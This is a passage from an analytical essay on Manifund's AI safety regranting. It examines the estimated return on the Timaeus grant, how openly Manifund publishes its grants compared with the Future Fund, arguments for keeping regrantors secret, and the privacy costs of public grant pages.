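1. Credit Timaeus with 20% of the $160 million, or $32 million.
2. Divide this by the $599,700 that Timaeus raised in 2023, for a return of about 53 times.
3. Multiply the $143,000 by 53, for about $7.6 million.

By this estimate, the Timaeus grant alone was worth more than the $5.2 million Manifund had budgeted for all its regranting to date.

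Manifund's decision to give Timaeus 20% of the credit is a guess, though perhaps a cautious one. Manifund estimates that about half of Resolution's founding team came from Timaeus and half from the British government's AI Security Institute. It gave Timaeus less than half the credit because Geoffrey Irving, who came from the institute, may deserve much of it. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* describes the grant as support for a new organization led by Irving. The claim holds as long as Timaeus deserves at least 14% of the credit.

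It is more sensitive to the size of the grant. NeuronFeed's *Resolution secures $160M grant to accelerate AI alignment research* reports that only $108 million is certain, and that the other $52 million depends on hiring targets and computing needs. Counting only the $108 million lowers the return to 36 times and the stake to about $5.15 million, just under the cost of the whole program.

Manifund also says it assumes that all the donations in a year count as one funding round and that Timaeus sold the same share of itself every year. The second assumption is a problem because issuing new shares in each round shrinks earlier investors' stakes, and Timaeus raised more money in 2024, 2025 and 2026. If it had sold a fifth of itself each time, the 2023 donors would have kept about half their original share, and the $143,000 would now be worth about $3.9 million.

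A more basic problem with the startup comparison is that a grant is a cost. Investors who buy into a company at a high price are betting on profits they will share. Coefficient Giving's $160 million shows that a large funder has high hopes for Resolution, but most of the research that would justify the money is still to come. Nor could anyone have sold a stake in Timaeus. Manifund has tried to build markets for such stakes, but concedes in *What happened to impact markets* that its small tests didn't work out.

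The calculation also gives the early donors credit for everything that followed. Richardson (2025), a Manifund employee, judged in *Reviewing AI safety regranting* that Timaeus would probably have received its later funding anyway, and that the regrants mainly brought it into existence several months sooner and made it more secure. But Hoogland is "pretty sure" the regrants helped him win money from SFF and others. A few months' head start for a good research group could easily be worth $143,000, but that is a much smaller claim than the calculation's $7.6 million.

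The Timaeus result can't show that regranting is better than other methods. SFF gave Timaeus $455,000 in the same year after an ordinary application, and by the same arithmetic SFF's stake would be worth about $24 million. Choosing the best grant after the fact can still be fair, because a funder that backs risky projects expects a few successes to make up for many failures. Manifund also compared the Timaeus grant with its whole budget, which in effect counted every other grant as worth nothing.

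The other successes Manifund highlights have similar limits. Its regrantors gave $335,000 to Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behavior and has grown to around forty people, but only after other funders had put in $2 million. A $190,000 grant from Dan Hendrycks paid for a widely used test of whether AI models have dangerous knowledge. Neuronpedia's first funding was a $2,500 regrant, and DeepMind and Anthropic now use its tools for studying the inside of AI models. These are good results for the money, but Manifund picked them by having an AI system rank its past regrants and taking most of its highlights from the top. It has backed 201 projects through regranting and doesn't seem to have published how many achieved their goals.

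## Public grant pages and named regrantors

For each regrant, Manifund publishes a page with the names of the regrantor and recipient, a description of the project, the amount, and the regrantor's written reasons. Anyone can comment on the page. In 2025, Manifund claimed to give more detail per grant than any other AI safety funder.

The Future Fund disclosed much less. Beckstead and colleagues put its "public grants" online in mid-2022, with a separate page for regrants. The word "public" suggests there may have been other grants that weren't listed. When a forum user asked whether the fund would name its regrantors, it replied that it wasn't planning to "for now". The public could see that Ought had received $5 million, but not who had recommended the grant.

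| Could the public see it? | Future Fund | Manifund |
|---|---|---|
| Regrantors' names | No | Yes |
| Recipients and amounts | For "public grants" | Yes |
| Regrantors' reasons | No | Yes |
| Proposals nobody funded | No | Yes |
| Regrantors' remaining budgets | No | Yes |
| Main donor's name | Yes | No, in 2023 |

Manifund's *Neel Nanda* page showed in 2026 that he had $69,225 left to give, and listed his past grants, the smallest of which was $719. Manifund also published its unsuccessful *OpenPhil Grant Application*. The exceptions to this openness were the anonymous donor and an early regrantor known by the pseudonym Qualy the Lightbulb.

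### One grant from proposal to payment

*Shallow review of AI safety 2024* (Leech, 2024) proposed updating a survey Leech had co-written the year before, which summarized every active project in the field. A basic update would take 80 hours and cost $8,000. A $13,000 version would add more checking and synthesis, and a $17,000 version would also add a section on academic work and a polished report for policymakers. Leech also answered questions about his track record and said he had no other funding.

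Nanda paid for the basic version. He wrote that a list of research areas with links was valuable to newcomers, but he wasn't convinced that much had changed since 2023. He also expected readers to catch most of the errors in the comments. Kidd and others added money. Leech then announced that a private donor would cover the difference and that work had started. He asked people to stop giving because he couldn't find a way to close the page.

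Matt Putz of Open Philanthropy commented that the organization planned to recommend another $5,000. Chen then approved the project for Manifund and posted his own reasons. Approval moves the money to the recipient's account on the site, and the recipient then withdraws it to a bank.

### The case for secrecy

The Future Fund's short reply gave no reason for keeping its regrantors' names private. In July 2022, in the comments on the fund's June update, other forum users suggested several reasons after someone asked for a list of regrantors by subject.

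Jeff Kaufman expected that people seeking grants would overwhelm anyone on a public list of regrantors. Regrantors were supposed to act on what they already knew rather than review applications.

Ryan Carey thought a public list would make the program easy to game and expose it to any single regrantor willing to fund something harmful. The second risk grows with the number of regrantors, because a harmful project needs only one of them to agree. If each regrantor had an independent 2% chance of backing such a project, an applicant who could ask them all would find a backer about 87% of the time with 100 regrantors, and 28% of the time with 16, the number Manifund had in 2023. The Future Fund's staff could still refuse the grant, but only if they recognized the harm.

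A commenter named only as Gavin worried that an applicant might read a regrantor's entire blog to write the perfect proposal. He also worried about friendships, because a known regrantor would start to wonder whether every new acquaintance wanted money. A former grantmaker had told him that flattery was part of why they quit. Gavin said he would probably turn down a public role himself. Linchuan Zhang shared the worry but wasn't sure the problem was worse than in other relationships where one person can offer the other a job or useful contacts. Gavin guessed that it was, because listening to applicants is explicitly a grantmaker's job.

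Gavin admitted that secrecy also led to favoritism, too little accountability, and people putting even more effort into socializing in the San Francisco Bay Area. He thought these problems were smaller, and added that the open call had given outsiders another way in. But the update he was commenting on had just announced that the fund planned no further open call in the next few months and had discontinued its public forms for suggesting grants. Outsiders who didn't know a regrantor therefore had few ways left to get funding. As a compromise, he suggested that regrantors post anonymous descriptions of what they wanted to fund, each with a form attached. This would have kept most of the benefits of secrecy, and it's a pity that the fund doesn't seem to have tried it.

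Manifund's regrantors did not get as many requests as Kaufman feared. At the launch, Chen worried instead that regrantors, who had held their budgets for a few weeks, were making grants more slowly than he expected. He hoped publicity would bring in more applications. The website also helps, because an applicant can post one proposal for every regrantor to read, and staff do the first screening.

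Manifund did less to prevent tailored proposals. Kidd's Manifund profile describes his ethical views and his concerns about AI, which an applicant could use. The strain on friendships is harder to judge, partly because people who dislike the idea as much as Gavin did would never have become Manifund regrantors.

### Did publicity do what Manifund hoped?

Manifund argues that publishing everything brings useful feedback, makes regrantors answerable for their decisions, and builds track records.

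Some of the feedback has been good. Brian Wang, who wanted money for research on antiviral drugs, told Manifund that discussing his proposal live with Becker was "a breath of fresh air". In the comments on another project, Kidd asked whether the applicants had permission to adapt other people's writing for a YouTube video. He also argued on Manifund for a grant to Epoch, a group that studies trends in AI, saying that outside money would make the group less dependent on OpenAI.

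Some proposals reached a much larger audience. According to Manifund, one for a bacterium meant to prevent tooth decay went to the top of the technology forum Hacker News and drew 171 comments there. This gave the founders publicity at a very early stage. Cases where a stranger's comment changed a regrantor's decision are much harder to find. Manifund also conceded in its review of 2023 that its feedback to recipients was only slightly better than other funders', and that there was little contact after a grant was made.

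Public discussion is weakest on a project's risks, where applicants may have good reasons to say little. In its 2023 proposal on Manifund, the team that became Timaeus acknowledged that its research might accelerate AI capabilities but declined to explain how. It planned a confidential assessment instead, so readers of the page could not judge the size of the risk.

There is better evidence for accountability, and the clearest example is a complaint about Manifund itself. Chen and Weinberg, then its only two staff, had given themselves budgets of $50,000 each. In the comments on the launch post, an anonymous user objected that the two were a couple and that Weinberg was young and had no record as a grantmaker. The user asked whether "corrupt" was too strong a word.

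Chen replied that they had recently married and that he had checked with Scott Alexander and the charity's advisers before hiring her. He said the budgets were mainly for testing the site as real users. Weinberg agreed that it looked bad and said that she had been reluctant at first, but that making grants herself had led her to fix many small problems with the site. She added that they had told their main donor in advance. Other users suggested that $10,000 would have been enough for testing. Chen thought that was too little, since it would pay for about one grant.

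The defense explains why they needed some money to give away, but not why their budgets had to match those of regrantors picked for their judgment. Nobody could have raised the same complaint about the Future Fund, because nobody outside it knew who held the budgets. The couple had to explain themselves in public, though there is no sign that the criticism changed either budget. Manifund included Weinberg in its 2026 list of people it wanted as regrantors and mentioned the marriage.

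Manifund also relies on disclosure for other conflicts of interest. Regrantors may fund their own projects, subject to closer checks by staff, and their written reasons for grants often include a section on conflicts. Disclosure restricts regrantors less than a ban would, and it works only if people read the grant pages.

Public pages also let readers compare promises with results. Richardson reported that Leech's survey came out in December 2024 without the polished report for policymakers. By then the project had raised about $26,000, more than the $17,000 Leech had asked for, and the surplus went toward the 2025 edition. Richardson added that Nanda was less sure than he was that the grant had been particularly good, a kind of doubt few funders publish about a grant of this size.

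A later Timaeus project had more mixed results. Timaeus' *Final update and close-out (August 2026)* (2026) reports that the group asked for $670,000 on Manifund and received $80,680. Of the four studies it had proposed, two contributed to published papers. Timaeus never did the third, and in the fourth it did not build the detector it had planned for hidden behavior in AI models. This is understandable, since it received only about an eighth of the money it requested. But it posted the update more than a year after the funded work had stopped, so readers relying on the grant page had to wait that long for the results.

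Track records have been the most disappointing part of Manifund's case, because few donors added to regrantors' budgets in 2023. This may be partly because donors at the time could read the reasons for a grant but could not yet see its results. Some results were available by 2026, and Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* uses them to ask for donations and links to a dashboard of every regrant Manifund has made.

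Manifund itself seems to have been the main user of the track records so far. Soon after the launch, it raised Hubinger's and Abramovitch's budgets by $50,000 each because it liked their early grants. It could have done this without making the records public, as the Future Fund had when it topped up the budgets of regrantors it thought were doing well, using records only its staff could see.

### Attracting other funders

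Making grants public seems to have helped recipients more than regrantors. Hoogland told Richardson that because Timaeus's first grant was public, other funders could easily see who was backing the work and why. He thought this had significantly helped Timaeus raise money later from SFF and others.

His team had applied to SFF before posting its proposal on Manifund, so SFF did not first learn of the project there. At most, Hubinger's public endorsement made SFF more confident in it. A private reference from Hubinger might have done the same, but SFF would have needed to know to ask him.

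Leech's survey is a clearer case of a funder discovering a project, because Putz said he had learned about it from a post by Chen on the EA Forum. Putz also pointed out that the survey would have been eligible for one of Open Philanthropy's existing programs, so Leech could have applied there directly, and the public post made up for the program being badly advertised. In 2026 Manifund wrote that Chen's post had led Coefficient Giving (then Open Philanthropy) "to fund the rest" of the survey, which took only $5,000, or about a fifth of the total.

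The third example is MATS, Kidd's training program. He told Manifund that someone had contacted him about funding it after seeing its page. Manifund didn't say who it was or whether they gave anything. MATS raised $190,000 through the site in 2023, but $150,000 came from one regrantor, Tristan Hume of Anthropic, who had visited the program and already thought highly of it.

These examples all come from Manifund or people it funded, and nobody has counted the public proposals that attracted no one. Promotion probably matters as much as having a page. Chen wrote about Leech's survey on a busy forum. A regrantor reposted the reasons for a $25,000 grant to a research group on the same forum, in *Why I funded PIBBSS*, and told readers that the group needed more money.

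### Grants that people would rather keep private

One of the first grants on the site paid medical bills. Manifund's *Medical Expenses for CHAI PhD Student* describes a researcher at an AI safety center in Berkeley who was losing money and working time to health problems. Weinberg first offered $10,000. After the two discussed the downsides of publicity for the student, Weinberg raised the offer to $13,000 because the grant and her identity would be public. Manifund also shows her withdrawals to her bank.

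Paying extra was considerate, but $3,000 is a guess at the price of something that can't easily be undone. The student might also have found it hard to refuse because she needed the money.

A commenter on the launch post thought information like this should eventually be visible only to donors. Chen replied that he would ideally keep almost nothing private, except dangerous knowledge such as how to build a bomb. He believed working in public had been very good for Manifold and was modeling Manifund on it. He also wasn't very worried, because Manifund was one small funder among many. He put the chance of a policy change within a year at perhaps 30%.

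Another user then objected more narrowly that, even if people in the field ought to see every grant, Manifund could make it harder for strangers to find one by searching for the recipient's name. Without such steps, someone with a nearly unique name risks much more by applying than a John Smith does. This objection seems right, and Chen's general defense of openness doesn't address it. Leaving recipients' names out of search results would have kept nearly all the benefits that Manifund claims for publicity.

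According to *Public reports are now optional for EA Funds grantees*, EA Funds had already heard from several people who weren't applying because they didn't want a public report. Some feared for their job prospects, and others might need money for mental health care. EA Funds made the reports optional because it decided that funding more people was worth the loss of transparency.

Manifund could avoid this choice only because other funders accepted private applications. It advised people with sensitive projects, whom full publicity suited worst, to try the LTFF (which has since closed), SFF or Open Philanthropy. Its record therefore can't show whether full publicity would work for a whole field.

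After FTX's collapse, a commenter on the EA Funds post asked whether people should still trust funders that don't disclose all their grants. None of Manifund's accounts of its disclosure policy presents it as a response to FTX. Its review of 2023 mentions the collapse to explain why grants had become so slow. Public grant pages would have done little to expose the fraud at FTX, because the problem was the source of the money. Manifund did not name the donor behind most of its regranting money in 2023.

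The policy does not appear to have changed. Manifund once discussed how it might handle private grants for EA Funds, in meeting notes it published, but it does not seem to have acted on the idea. In late November 2026, Manifund still described everything about itself as public, including its proposals and finances.
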